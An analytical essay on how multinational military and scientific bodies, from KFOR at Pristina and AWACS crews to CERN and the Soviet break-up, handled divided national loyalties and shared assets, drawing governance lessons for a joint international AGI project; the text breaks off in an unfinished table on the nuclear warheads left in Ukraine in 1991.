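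Time's *Yeltsin's Fast Break Generals* cites Russian military sources who said that angry generals had improvised the move, no earlier than 10 June. Yeltsin's close aides insisted that he had known of it or even ordered it. Both groups had an interest in their version, since the generals could take credit for a popular action and the aides could show that their president was in charge.

Yeltsin's own words suggest that the generals were responsible. In *Telephone Conversation with Russian President Yeltsin* (1999), the White House's official record of a call on 13 June, he promises Clinton to find "the one in the military who initiated this" and asks him to repeat the name of the Russian general at the airfield. But any anger at Zavarzin did not stop Yeltsin from promoting him, according to RFE/RL's *Newsline* (1999).

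A contingent that obeys its capital may thus be obeying a ministry or a general staff rather than the head of government. In a joint AGI project too, a defence ministry or an intelligence service could give instructions to engineers on loan from its country before the prime minister had decided anything, and the engineers would have no easy way to tell whether the prime minister had approved them.

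### Clark's two employers

Besides his NATO post, Clark commanded all American forces in Europe, so he answered to the Pentagon as well as to the alliance's council. Auerswald, Saideman and Tierney (2006), in *How to Kill a Military Career*, use him to explore what an officer who answers to two authorities will do. They expect control over his career and close oversight to influence him, as they would influence the commander of a national contingent. They also predict that he will follow a single government over a committee, because committees are slow to agree on an order.

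Their evidence comes from the air war, not the airfield, and they point out that one case cannot properly test three hypotheses. The evidence is also mixed. In Bosnia, before the air war, Clark told his officers to be more aggressive but to keep it from Washington, since a strategy put on paper and circulated would be "dead". Once the bombing started, the White House began approving each day's targets, and he had much less freedom.

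At Skopje that Sunday, Clark cited Solana's approval when Jackson objected, and he pressed on after Guthrie disagreed with him, but he stopped when Shelton told him to. The Russian contingent, the British generals and Clark, the supreme commander, all ended up doing what their own national chains of command wanted.

Senator John Warner, who chaired the armed services committee, drew a different lesson and suggested that America might have to insist on filling all the key posts in NATO's chain of command. Shelton told the committee that he found Jackson's actions "troubling", although by Fox's account Shelton had backed them at the time. Fox adds that the Americans had played more red cards than any other nation since KFOR's arrival. The Irish Times' *`Clash of the generals' hints at US, British tensions* reported that a Downing Street spokesman admitted only to "discussions" between the two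 generals.

### What the airfield was worth

Russia used the airfield to bargain for a larger role in Kosovo. In a call documented in the Clinton Presidential Library's records, Gore complained that when Zavarzin first met Jackson for talks, he said he had instructions only to listen. An 11-vehicle convoy brought supplies from Bosnia by road, according to Democracy Now!'s *Russia’s Role in Peacekeeping in Kosovo*. On 14 June, Clinton and Yeltsin agreed that the Russians could stay at the airfield but that Russia would send no more troops until there was a settlement, as the White House record of their call shows.

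One American proposal would have made divided loyalty part of the settlement. Kaufman drafted talking points in which Clinton would offer Yeltsin a joint sector. Each side's general would command his own troops and report both to KFOR's commander and to his own capital. "We would work together as long as we can agree," the draft said. Another option was a neutral sector under a Finnish commander with a Russian deputy.

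The US and Russian defence ministers agreed on Russia's role after three days of talks, according to DVIDS's *U.S.-Russia Agree on Kosovo Role*. Russia would help run the airfield and station battalions in other countries' sectors, but would not get a sector of its own. Russian troops left the airfield in July 2003.

The seizure got Russia's demands a more serious hearing, but it didn't get Russia what it most wanted. A few hundred soldiers could take the airfield in one night, but with the airspace closed, they could be reached only by a long road and depended on the patience of the army around them. Nobody could besiege a copy of an AI system's weights in this way.

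### The Kosovo riots, March 2004

Five years later KFOR had more than 17,000 troops in Kosovo, but several contingents did very little when riots broke out. On 17 and 18 March 2004, after reports that Serbs had caused the drowning of three Albanian boys, crowds of Albanians attacked Serbs and other minorities in more than 30 places. Nineteen people died, over 900 were injured, and about 4,000 fled their homes. Rioters burned hundreds of houses and around 30 Orthodox churches and monasteries.

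In Prizren, German soldiers mostly stayed in their base while a crowd burned the old Serb quarter, although UN police had asked them for help. At Svinjare, in the north, rioters destroyed the Serbs' houses a few hundred metres from a French base. The troops there got the villagers out but did not stop the burning. At Caglavica, just outside Pristina, Swedish soldiers and others fought off a large crowd for most of a day.

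National caveats explain part of this. Some governments had barred their troops from riot control, and others had barred theirs from leaving their own sector. German law did not allow soldiers abroad to use tear gas, so a German officer facing a crowd had few options between a shield and a rifle. Germany changed the law afterwards.

But a ban on leaving the sector can't explain why soldiers failed to protect houses within sight of their own base. KFOR's commander at the time, Holger Kammerhoff, was a German general, so the trouble in Prizren wasn't caused by a foreign commander's lack of authority over Germans. The riots broke out almost everywhere at once, and many units had come equipped to deter the Yugoslav army, not to push back civilians. German officials defended the decision in Prizren as one that put lives before buildings, a choice an officer could have made without any caveat.

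NATO pressed its members to lift their restrictions after the riots. Saideman and Auerswald report that violence in the town of Mitrovica in 2008, after Kosovo declared independence, may have revealed caveats that governments had never disclosed. Several NATO officers mentioned the episode to them.

None of these contingents took a side. Their governments did not want Serb villages to burn and had nothing to gain from it, but some had sent soldiers on the understanding that they would not have to fight a crowd.

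### The Congo, 1960–61

The UN sent a force to the Congo in July 1960, when the army mutinied and Belgian troops intervened days after independence. In September the president, Joseph Kasavubu, dismissed the prime minister, Patrice Lumumba, who tried to dismiss Kasavubu in return. UN officials closed the airports and the radio station in the capital, Léopoldville. They meant to keep the peace, but the closures hurt Lumumba more, because Kasavubu could still broadcast from Brazzaville, across the river. The army chief, Joseph Mobutu, then took power.

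Several governments had sent troops believing they were supporting Lumumba's government. In December Mobutu's soldiers arrested Lumumba, and the UN did not free him. Guinea, Morocco, Indonesia and the United Arab Republic (then a union of Egypt and Syria) were among those that decided to withdraw their troops. The force shrank from about 20,000 to about 15,000 in early 1961.

These governments had a stake in who ruled the Congo and had soldiers there, yet none used them to hold a town or an airport for Lumumba's side. Announcing the withdrawals and shipping the troops out took weeks, which gave the UN time to look for replacements. India sent a brigade of nearly 5,000 in the spring, after the Security Council had authorised force as a last resort to prevent civil war. Lumumba's enemies had already killed him in January.

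Ghana's conduct is harder to explain by national loyalty. Its president, Kwame Nkrumah, was one of Lumumba's closest allies. For a few days, Ghanaian soldiers under UN command guarded the Léopoldville radio station, the most useful building in the country to Lumumba. When he came to broadcast on 11 September, they turned him away. He sent Nkrumah a furious letter, and Nkrumah replied that the affair had put him in an embarrassing position.

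### Cyprus, December 1963

When Cyprus became independent from Britain in 1960, a treaty allowed Greece to keep 950 soldiers on the island and Turkey 650. The treaty also set up a joint headquarters, whose command was to rotate among Cypriot, Greek and Turkish officers.

Fighting broke out between Greek and Turkish Cypriots in Nicosia, the capital, on 21 December 1963. Within days the Turkish contingent left its barracks and took up positions on the northern edge of the city, on both sides of the road to the port of Kyrenia. The joint headquarters had not ordered the move and did not stop it. Turkish warplanes also flew low over Nicosia.

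At the end of the month Britain organised a truce force that formally included both contingents, but the Turkish soldiers stayed where they were. They remained there after UN peacekeepers arrived in March 1964. In April the president of Cyprus, Archbishop Makarios, declared the treaty at an end because the Turkish contingent would not return to barracks. UN soldiers did not take over patrolling the road until that October, by agreement with Turkey.

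Turkey saw this as protecting Turkish Cypriots, who were in real danger, and its contingent took a stretch of road, not a weapon or a treasury. But the contingent occupied that road for its own government while it belonged to a joint command. It held the road for months because nobody wanted to fight Turkey for it. The joint headquarters had an agreed structure and a rota of commanders, but by the end of that December it apparently had no influence over anyone's soldiers.

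### Greenland, January 2026

In January 2026 the United States, which has the most powerful army in NATO, threatened to take territory from Denmark, another member. President Trump renewed his demand for Greenland and for a time would not rule out force. The Danish prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, warned that an American attack on an ally would end NATO.

Germany, France, Sweden, Norway and other allies sent small numbers of soldiers to Greenland for an exercise. Denmark led the exercise, so the soldiers did not have to take orders from NATO's supreme commander, who is by custom an American. Trump threatened eight European countries with tariffs. On 21 January, at Davos, he said he would not use force. He dropped the tariff threat after talks with NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte.

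Politicians contained the quarrel before any officer had to choose publicly between NATO and a national government, so it is poor evidence of what the supreme commander or his European staff would have done. But the allies' choice of a Danish-led exercise suggests that they preferred Danish leadership when the alliance's commander came from the country they might have to oppose.

### What separates refusal from seizure

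When troops refuse an order, their government usually wants to keep them out of an operation. Germany did not want to take control of Prizren in 2004, and Britain did not want the runway enough to fight for it in 1999. Russia and Turkey, however, each had a direct stake in who controlled a particular place. A government without such a stake would gain nothing by seizing anything and would create trouble for itself.

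The troops also have to be close by. The Russians were a night's drive from Pristina, and the Turkish contingent's camp was on the outskirts of Nicosia. A government whose nearest battalion is an ocean away will probably have to negotiate.

Speed mattered most at Pristina, where the Russians had held the airfield for more than a day by the time Clinton and Yeltsin spoke on the Sunday. Refusing an order does not require the same speed, because an officer can call their government after the order arrives, and the government can take its time to decide.

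These three conditions may be necessary for a seizure, but they are not sufficient. All three were arguably present in Léopoldville in September 1960, yet Ghana's soldiers obeyed the UN. Nkrumah still hoped that the UN would help Lumumba, and defying it would have risked a fight with other African contingents. In 2026 the United States had a stake in Greenland, a base on the island and the means to move quickly, but it took nothing.

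Both governments that seized something had weak ties to the joint command. Russia had not joined KFOR, and the headquarters in Cyprus had never commanded anyone in practice. In the nine crises, no contingent that had come under a force commander's working authority seized anything from that force for its own government. Perhaps serving in a joint command makes officers less willing to seize things from it. Or UN and NATO contingents may seldom have held anything worth seizing, in which case their record should not reassure the sponsors of an AGI project. Two seizures are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

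A seizure also needs fewer people to say yes than a response to it does. One capital, or part of one, sent the Russian column. Clark's plan for the Friday needed France, Britain and the United States to agree. Suppose each had approved with a probability of 0.8, independently of the others. The chance that all three would approve was then

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51,

or about even, although each government on its own was strongly inclined to help. The figures are invented, and real governments influence one another, but each further consent that a plan requires lowers its chances.

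Closing the airspace also required the consent of three governments, Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria, and it worked within a day. Each could agree without sending soldiers to face the Russians.

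## Mixed crews and international staff

In all nine crises, each contingent was made up of people from one country. A Turkish officer in Nicosia who wanted to take a road in 1963 had to persuade only other Turks. A laboratory could mix nationalities in every team, so that an engineer who wanted to follow their government would have no existing team of compatriots to act with. Armed forces have occasionally mixed their crews this way, and civilian organisations do so routinely.

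### Radar crews from a dozen countries

NATO's airborne warning and control system (AWACS) aircraft are the best military example. The E-3A is a converted Boeing airliner with a large rotating radar on its back and no weapons. From an altitude of 9,150 metres, the radar covers 312,000 square kilometres (NATO, 2011), about the area of Poland. The crew track other aircraft and direct allied fighters towards them, so the E-3A serves as a command post as well as a surveillance aircraft.

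NATO agreed to set up the force in 1978 and based it at Geilenkirchen, in western Germany. The member states that pay for the aircraft own them jointly, and each crew includes several nationalities. When four of the aircraft patrolled Turkish airspace in 2003, their crews came from twelve countries and about a third of the crew members were German, according to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court.

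The Germans on board still belong to the German air force. An air force headquarters in Cologne, whose senior legal adviser wrote *AWACS-Einsatz ohne Parlamentsbeschluss?* (Dreist 2004), had authority over the German part of the Geilenkirchen unit. The mixed crews therefore still had a second chain of command, with each government's chain leading to a few seats in many aircraft.

In April 1993 NATO was about to enforce a UN ban on flights over Bosnia, and AWACS crews were to find violators and guide fighters to them. Many German politicians believed their constitution barred German soldiers from any operation beyond defending the alliance. The Free Democrats, the junior party in Helmut Kohl's coalition, asked the constitutional court to stop the German airmen in the crews from taking part. Cabinet members argued against each other before the judges and hinted that the government might fall,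 according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bonn Dispute Grows Over Role in Bosnia* (1993).

NATO's secretary general, Manfred Wörner, told the court that the German crews were "decisive", The Independent reported. The judges had no time to settle the constitutional question, so they compared the harm of grounding the Germans if the flights were later found lawful with the harm of letting them fly if the flights were later found unlawful. Germans made up more than 30 per cent of the unit's military personnel, and the court decided by five votes to three that grounding them would do more harm.

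Mixed crews had made it harder for Germany to leave, because its absence would have weakened every other country's crews too. But three judges voted for withdrawal, and two more votes would have emptied about a third of the seats days before the operation began. In July 1994 the court ruled that Germany could join such operations if the Bundestag approved each armed deployment, and that the government had to bring the soldiers home if the Bundestag demanded it. The rule applies to a single German radar operator in a mixed crew as well as to a German battalion.

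During the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, the German government tried to avoid a Bundestag vote on German participation in AWACS flights over Turkey. The foreign minister, Joschka Fischer, said that Germany would remove its crew members if Turkey entered the war, according to DW's *Germany to End AWACS Missions If Turkey Enters War*. The Federal Constitutional Court (2008) later held that their participation had required the Bundestag's approval.

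### Germany leaves the Libya flights

On 17 March 2011 Germany abstained when the Security Council authorised force to protect civilians in Libya. Within a week it pulled out of NATO's operations in the Mediterranean. It withdrew 60 to 70 airmen from the AWACS flights there and took two frigates and two other ships, with 550 personnel, back under German command, according to SAnews' *Germany withdraws from NATO operations* (2011).

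Unlike the sailors, who took their ships with them, the airmen left their aircraft behind. An E-3A carries about 16 people, so the departing Germans could have filled roughly four aircraft. But they had been spread across mixed crews, so NATO had to find people for the empty seats instead of losing four aircraft.

Germany helped it do so. Germany had so far stayed out of AWACS flights in Afghanistan, but on 25 March the Bundestag voted 407 to 113 to send 300 more soldiers there for them. This freed crews from other countries for Libya, according to Stars and Stripes' *Germany to increase role in Afghanistan, stay out of Libya* (2011).

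The Libya detachment, at Trapani in Sicily, was small enough for this to work. It had two full crews and a reserve crew, about 100 people, according to Northern Skies Aviation. They worked beside about 80 British personnel, who had brought two British radar aircraft. DVIDS's *Canadian flag lowering ceremony* (2014) reports that Canadians in the NATO unit served 1,961 days in theatre during the 221-day campaign, which works out at about nine Canadians a day. It is less clear how the other allies divided up the German seats. The detachment's crews still directed all of NATO's air operations over Libya until the campaign ended in October, according to NATO's *Last Air Mission of Unified Protector concluded* (2011).

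This withdrawal was friendly. Germany did not want the campaign to fail, and it offered a swap that made its absence easier to accept. A government that wanted to stop the flights would have offered nothing and might have tried to ground the aircraft. The aircraft were based at Geilenkirchen, in Germany, where German police could have blocked the runway regardless of the crews' nationality.

The swap also depended on other countries having people trained for the same jobs. If only Germans had known how to repair the radar, losing a handful of them could have grounded the whole fleet. Canada, a founding member, left the unit completely in August 2014, and the remaining countries kept it running.

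### The Multilateral Force

In the 1960s the United States proposed mixed crews to stop any one country from taking a nuclear-armed ship. Priest's *In Common Cause* describes the plan, called the Multilateral Force, as a fleet that the participating NATO members would own, control and man together. President Kennedy proposed 25 ships with eight Polaris nuclear missiles each, or 200 missiles in all. American planners hoped a share in the fleet would keep West Germany from wanting its own nuclear weapons.

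A captain who decided to take such a ship home would have needed foreigners in the engine room to keep the engines running, and foreigners on the bridge and in the missile crew to cooperate. Technical locks on the weapons would have been a further obstacle.

The US Navy tested mixed crews on a destroyer, the USS Claude V. Ricketts, for 18 months from mid-1964. Wikimedia Commons' *NATO sailors on USS Claude V. Ricketts (DDG-5) in 1965* lists the crew by country: 174 Americans, 42 West Germans, 32 Italians, 26 Greeks, 26 Britons, 18 Dutch and 11 Turks. In some cases men of all seven nations shared one living space, according to the American forces' newspaper Stars and Stripes (1964). Each sailor's government set his pay. Some also received a few extra cents a day in place of the alcohol allowance they would have had at home, because US Navy ships are dry.

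By July 1965 mixed manning had been judged feasible and free of morale problems, according to *Mixed-Manning “Feasible”* (1965), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press. The trial showed that sailors from seven navies could run a modern warship together. It was a poor test of whether mixing crews prevents one country from seizing the ship, because the only navy with enough men aboard to do so, the US Navy, already owned it. Americans made up 53 per cent of the crew, and the commanding officer was also American, according to a photograph caption at the National Maritime Museum.

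The plan failed for political reasons. The allies were to help pay for missiles that they could not fire without American consent. France was building its own nuclear force and wanted no part in the plan. Harold Wilson's government, which took office in Britain in October 1964, proposed a looser arrangement that relied more on national units. The Soviet Union objected to giving West Germany any share in nuclear weapons, and this objection made a treaty against their spread harder to negotiate. In December 1964 President Johnson stopped pressing the allies to agree, although the Ricketts sailed with its mixed crew for another year. NATO later set up the Nuclear Planning Group, where the allies could discuss nuclear policy without sharing a fleet.

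A mixed crew would have made it harder to steal a ship, but the governments were arguing about who could decide to fire. The sponsors of a joint AGI project could have the same argument about who may approve a training run, even if their engineers came from different countries and worked in mixed teams.

### Harder to take, easier to disrupt

Suppose that a project has many teams of five and that a third of its staff come from one country. If the project keeps nationalities apart, that country fills a third of the teams completely. If it assigns people to teams at random, the chance that all five members of a team come from that country is

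(1/3)⁵ ≈ 0.004,

or about one in 240. A government that wanted to take over a team's work would nearly always need help from foreigners.

But if the same government recalls its people, the chance that a mixed team loses at least one member is

1 − (2/3)⁵ ≈ 0.87.

A withdrawal would eliminate a third of the teams and leave the rest fully staffed if they were organised in national blocks, while nearly nine in ten mixed teams would have a vacancy. Whether that matters depends on how easily the remaining members can cover the work, as the allies did over Libya.

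Mixing nationalities therefore makes it less likely that a split will leave each country with a working piece of the project. Governments can still withdraw their people, and a withdrawal then affects almost every team. The protection against theft also assumes that the theft takes several people. Sailing a destroyer away takes an engine-room crew, but one engineer with enough access might copy a file of model weights alone. A mixed team would be an obstacle only if the system required colleagues of other nationalities to approve the copy, or if they were likely to notice it.

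### People who work for the organisation itself

An organisation can try to weaken governments' power of recall by hiring people directly. Under Article 100 of the UN Charter, UN staff "shall not seek or receive instructions from any government" or from any other outside authority, and member states promise not to try to influence them. Troops under UN command have a similar rule, but the UN pays, promotes and dismisses its own officials, so it has more influence over them than a force commander has over a colonel from a national contingent.

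Governments have pressured these officials anyway. During the anti-communist investigations of the early 1950s, the first Secretary-General, Trygve Lie, dismissed American staff who had refused to answer a Senate committee's questions, and he let the FBI work inside UN headquarters. The UN's administrative tribunal later awarded several of them compensation.

The Soviet Union generally let its citizens work at the UN only on loan. Vladimir Yakimetz, a Soviet citizen on the UN staff, applied for asylum in the United States in 1983, and the UN let his contract run out that December although his superiors wanted to keep him. He challenged the decision and lost, and in 1987 the International Court of Justice found no grounds to overturn the result. So despite Article 100 of its charter, the UN employed some people whose jobs depended on their governments.

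| | National block | Seconded staff in mixed teams | Direct employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays and promotes them | The home government | Usually the home government | The organisation |
| How the home government can remove them | It orders the unit home | It recalls each person | It has no right to, but can threaten passports, relatives or prosecution |
| What the organisation loses if they go | A whole unit and its equipment | People from many teams | Only those who give in or choose to leave |
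| What they could seize without foreign help | Whatever the unit holds | Whatever one person or a few people can reach | The same |
| Example | The German ships in 2011 | The German airmen in 2011 | UN officials |

### Whom seconded officials feel loyal to

Most research on seconded staff concerns the European Commission, the European Union's executive, which borrows officials from national ministries for a few years at a time. The ministries keep paying these officials and expect them back. Under the rules, the officials must serve only the Commission and take no instructions from home.

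The Norwegian political scientist Jarle Trondal studied these officials with van den Berg and Suvarierol in *The Compound Machinery of Government*, which combines 50 interviews with three surveys. The surveys drew 169 replies: 72 from a mostly Swedish and Norwegian group of officials, 46 from Dutch officials then at the Commission, and 51 from Dutch officials who had left it. They asked how loyal respondents felt to various bodies in their current jobs. The figures below are the shares of the two Dutch groups who answered "very strong" or "fairly strong".

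| Loyal to | At the Commission | Back home |
|---|---|---|
| The unit they work in | 98% | 90% |
| The Commission as a whole | 70% | 42% |
| The EU as a whole | 63% | 70% |
| Their home ministry | 73% | 77% |
| Their national government | 13% | 45% |

Trondal and his co-authors conclude that seconded officials act largely independently of their governments while in Brussels but lose much of their attachment to the Commission once they leave. The two columns describe different people, so differences between the respondents may explain part of the gap.

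The conclusion also depends on how one classifies the home ministry. Trondal and colleagues count loyalty to it as "departmental", like loyalty to a unit in Brussels, rather than national. Yet the ministry would be the one contacting officials in a dispute with the Commission, and the Dutch officials at the Commission were about as likely to feel loyal to their home ministry (73 per cent) as to the Commission (70 per cent).

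On ordinary days, home governments seldom phoned their officials at the European Commission. Officials described their position as "out of sight, out of mind", and one recalled that his boss from home had visited his department at the Commission without stopping to see him. Dutch civil servants had orders to avoid another official in Brussels in case he passed on confidential information. Practice varied by country, and several Dutch and Scandinavian officials thought France consulted its people in the Commission directly and made much more use of them. One former Dutch official said his superior at the Commission had used him to leak information to his ministry at home.

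*National officials working for the Commission display a surprising amount of independence* (Trondal, Murdoch and Geys, 2015) uses a larger survey, sent in early 2011 to all 1,098 national experts then at the Commission, of whom about 400 replied. It compares how far each official felt like a representative of the Commission and of their home government. On average, they felt more like representatives of the Commission. Officials who expected to return to their old employer were only slightly less independent, if at all. Fair treatment seemed to matter more, since those who felt that the Commission treated them like its permanent staff identified with it more strongly.

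This is some evidence against the model of divided command set out earlier, in which an officer follows whoever can reward or punish him most. These officials did not feel like their governments' agents, even though their pay and promotion came from home. But most of their ministries took little interest in them, so they had little to fear from home.

The surveys have other weaknesses. People who have promised to be independent will tend to say that they are, and those who volunteer to work in Brussels probably like the EU already. Connolly and Kassim (2016), in *Supranationalism in question*, criticise research on the Commission's staff for relying on small samples or particular subgroups. The 2011 survey avoided this by approaching every national expert, but nearly two-thirds did not reply, and officials who took orders from home had good reason not to.

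Above all, loyalty in routine work is weak evidence of loyalty in a crisis. An expert who drafts fisheries rules can be loyal to both the Commission and their national ministry, because neither asks for anything that would hurt the other. None of the officials were asked to imagine that their government had just ordered them home. The German airmen left their crews in 2011, though they may have been as attached to them as these officials were to their units.

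### CERN and its Russian scientists

The European physics laboratory CERN, near Geneva, offers evidence from a real break between governments. Many of its scientists are paid by a university or institute at home, so their position is similar to that of seconded staff. Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024) reports that about 1,000 scientists from Russian institutes took part in CERN's work before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Several hundred of them belonged to the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, formally an international organisation, at Dubna, near Moscow.

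CERN itself broke with the Russian government after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Its Council, where the member states sit, suspended Russia's observer status within two weeks and stopped issuing passes to people from Russian institutes that summer. Those who already had passes could stay until the cooperation agreement ran out. In December 2023 the Council decided not to renew the agreement, and all relations with Russian institutions were to end on 30 November 2024 (CERN, 2023), 33 months after the invasion.

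The CERN Council excluded scientists by institute rather than nationality, so a Russian physicist employed by a German university could continue working with CERN, while one employed at a Moscow institute could not. About 500 scientists still had links to Russian institutes in September 2024, according to The Moscow Times (2024). By the end of November, fewer than 350 did, and most of them lived outside the Geneva area, according to blue News' *Cern ends collaboration with institutes from Russia and Belarus* (2024).

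About 90 found new employers in Europe or the United States and stayed. CERN gave priority to people who would be in danger at home, some of whom had signed statements against the Russian government, and to people who would be hard to replace on the accelerator or the experiments. Others lost their affiliation and their right to live near Geneva. About 100 doctoral students had to leave but kept access to CERN's data for a year to finish their theses. Colleagues took over the departing scientists' tasks and know-how. CERN's research director, Joachim Mnich, told Physics Today that he thought the handover had mostly worked.

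The 90 does not measure loyalty to CERN, because many of the others had always worked from Russia, and some probably wanted to stay but could find no job. It does show that people will leave a home institution for a joint project if they have time and somebody else hires them. If a government ordered its engineers home from an AGI project overnight, they would have neither the time nor a new employer, unless the project had arranged in advance to employ them itself.

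The Russian authorities also wanted to decide where their scientists went. Meduza's *Concerning CERN* (2024) reports that CERN kept its separate agreement with the Dubna institute because only 13 of its 23 members voted to end it, short of the two-thirds required. This might have let Russian physicists continue under an international affiliation. But Mikhail Kovalchuk, who heads the Kurchatov Institute, a large state research centre in Moscow, forbade his staff to use that route. He called the return of Russia's specialists a "gift" and said, "they're our people". CERN's own restrictions also limited the route, since they already barred newcomers from Dubna.

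Russia remains a member of ITER, the experimental fusion reactor that seven partners are building in southern France. The EU has cut many other ties with Moscow but still relies on Russian expertise and technology there, according to Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026). At CERN, the partners had to replace 2.3 million Swiss francs a year in Russian funding for running the experiments, plus equipment worth about 50 million, and could afford to do so. The German court reasoned similarly in 1993, when it let the airmen fly because the other allies could not easily have done without them.

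## Who keeps the weapons when a joint command breaks up

Weapons are easier to take than a particle accelerator like CERN's, which stayed in its tunnel near Geneva when CERN ended its work with Russian institutes. If a command that holds weapons in common splits, much depends on which partner physically has them and which can make them work, and these may be different partners. One government may have a nuclear warhead in a bunker guarded by its own soldiers but be unable to set it off, because the codes are held by another government with nobody within a thousand kilometres of the bunker.

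### American bombs on allied bases

The United States has kept nuclear weapons in Europe since September 1954. In December 1957, two months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the American joint chiefs of staff proposed a NATO stockpile. The United States would keep custody of the weapons and only its president could authorise their use, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023). Allies would supply many of the aircraft and missiles to deliver them.

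An allied squadron could carry out a nuclear strike only if two governments agreed. The Americans had to release the bomb, and the ally had to order its pilot to fly. The British army, navy and air force all had American weapons on such "dual-key" terms during the Cold War, according to the Oxford Research Group.

The Thor missiles in Britain used two physical keys. A British officer's key began the launch, and an American officer's key armed the warhead. But there was no real protection against the British seizing the American key, according to doc.surf's *Nuclear sharing*, so the need for American consent depended on nobody at a British air base using force.

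This kind of risk worried President Kennedy, who stopped sending more weapons to allies until there were plans for coded locks. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified American documents, records that officials wanted the locks to prevent "an Ally Seizing a Weapon" or a "psychotic attempt" to fire one. On 6 June 1962 Kennedy ordered the locks for every nuclear weapon in NATO commands, including those meant for American troops (White House, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO*, 1962). A locked weapon will not work until someone enters the code, so an ally that stole one would have to solve a difficult engineering problem before it could use the weapon.

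Italy wanted "control in the use" of any nuclear weapon on its territory. An ally can refuse to provide its pilots and aircraft, but the United States has other nuclear weapons and other ways to deliver them, so an ally's refusal has less effect than an American one. NATO still describes American control and custody of the bombs in Europe as "absolute". The Financial Times has reported talks that might let more allies host the aircraft that carry the bombs. Washington alone would still authorise the bombs' use, according to Alberque's *FT article on expanding NATO nuclear*.

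There is no public record of an ally trying to take one of these weapons, so it is hard to say how well the arrangement would hold up in a serious dispute. The collapse of the Soviet Union is a better test.

### One army and eleven governments

The Soviet armed forces served a single state, not a coalition to which republics had lent soldiers. Their officers had sworn an oath to that state, and when it dissolved they had no home government until they chose one. The contingents in a multinational force already have home governments, so such a force could probably split faster and along clearer lines. But the Soviet case resembles a joint AGI project in a way that most peacekeeping does not, because the most valuable weapons had been common property and several successor states could say they had helped pay for them.

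On 8 December 1991 the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus declared the Soviet Union at an end and founded the Commonwealth of Independent States, a loose association that most other republics soon joined. On 25 December the last Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, handed the nuclear launch codes to Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, as Pifer (2011) recounts in *The Trilateral Process*. Five days later, eleven Commonwealth leaders agreed in Minsk to keep nuclear weapons under a joint command. The agreement required Yeltsin to decide on their use jointly with the leaders of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, where the other long-range weapons were based, but only he had the codes.

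Marshal Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, the last Soviet defence minister, took command of the Commonwealth's forces and tried to keep them together. In January 1992 he disclosed that only five of the eleven states wanted unified armed forces, although all accepted a single nuclear command. He asked for two years to reorganise an army of 3.7 million "without losses, tears and blood", according to Deseret News' *Only 5 Members of CIS Agree to Unified Armies*. Instead, a summit on 14 February formally divided the forces, and Shaposhnikov conceded that each member state was entitled to its own army, the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported. Russia created its own army in May, leaving him with little to command.

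Many officers wanted him to succeed. In a poll of officers' representatives who met in Moscow on 17 January, 71 per cent favoured restoring the Soviet Union, and 79 per cent thought the military should have the final say on its own future. The officers had similar training, a common grievance and access to about 29,000 nuclear weapons, but there is no evidence that commanders planned to stop the break-up by force. They depended on the new governments for money, and many had hoped that the Commonwealth would preserve a unified army. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who fears that people of different nationalities will collude.

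### The oath and the tanks

Ukraine acted faster than Shaposhnikov. On 6 December 1991, two days before the Soviet Union was declared dissolved, its parliament adopted a military oath, and the defence minister, Kostiantyn Morozov, took it in the chamber. Twenty-eight generals and more than 300 officers from the ministry and general staff took it on 3 January 1992, according to the historian Yaroslav Tynchenko. Ukraine then required the oath of everyone in non-strategic units on its territory. Soldiers could swear it, leave the military or go to Russia. Morozov also ordered units to stop communicating directly with the general staff in Moscow.

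By mid-February, a reported 400,000 people had sworn loyalty to Ukraine. Within about ten weeks, Ukraine had taken over from Moscow in paying, promoting and commanding these soldiers. It did so largely without fighting, probably because Moscow had little left to offer anyone who refused the oath.

When the Soviet Union broke up, the republics mostly kept the conventional arms on their territory, according to Mariana Budjeryn, a historian of Ukraine's nuclear disarmament (*When Ukraine Traded Nuclear Weapons for Security Assurances*, Arms Control Today, 2022). This favoured Ukraine partly by accident. Turkey and Norway had objected to Soviet weapons near their borders during talks on a treaty to limit conventional forces in Europe, so the Soviet army had concentrated many of them in Ukraine and Belarus. But Russian companies made most of the spare parts, and according to an estimate in one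 document from the period, the weapons would be unusable in five to ten years without them.

### The Black Sea Fleet

The Black Sea Fleet's main base was at Sevastopol in Crimea, but its location did not settle who got it. Its ships could sail away, and its personnel had not collectively sworn loyalty to Ukraine. On 5 April 1992 Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, decreed that a Ukrainian navy be formed from the fleet. Two days later Yeltsin decreed that the fleet was Russian, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *That sinking feeling* (2024).

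That summer the crew of the patrol ship SKR-112 took it to the Ukrainian port of Odesa, escorted by two Ukrainian border vessels. Borysfen Intel's *Crimea 94*, a Ukrainian account, credits the episode with pushing Moscow to compromise. A Russian negotiator, writing in *Russia in Global Affairs*, complained that Ukraine had ignored a moratorium on unilateral steps.

In August the two presidents put the fleet, about 300 ships, under joint command until 1995, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Russia and Ukraine Agree To Joint Control of Fleet*. They would choose its commanders together, and each country would supply half the conscripts, who would swear loyalty to their own state.

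In September 1993 Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, agreed to sell Ukraine's share of the Black Sea Fleet to Russia in return for the cancellation of $2.5 billion in energy debts, but the deal collapsed after an outcry in Kyiv. An agreement of June 1995 gave Russia most of the fleet, though the figures differ. According to the naval analyst Volodymyr Zablotskyi, Russia got 81.7 per cent of the ships and Ukraine 18.3 per cent. He gives the totals as 388 and 137 vessels, which would make Ukraine's share 26 per cent, so the percentages and the totals probably cover different classes of vessel. Novaya Gazeta Europe puts Russia's total at 338.

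Ukraine kept the port because it was on Ukrainian territory, and under a final settlement in May 1997 it leased much of the port to Russia for 20 years at $97.75 million a year. Russia had gained most of the ships because of Ukraine's debts and its own hold over the crews.

### The warheads in Ukraine

Ukraine also had the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal on its territory. The numbers below are from Pifer and from Budjeryn (2022), in *Non-Proliferation and State Succession*.

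| Weapons in Ukraine at the end of 1991 | Number | Obstacle to Ukrainian use | When the warheads reached Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
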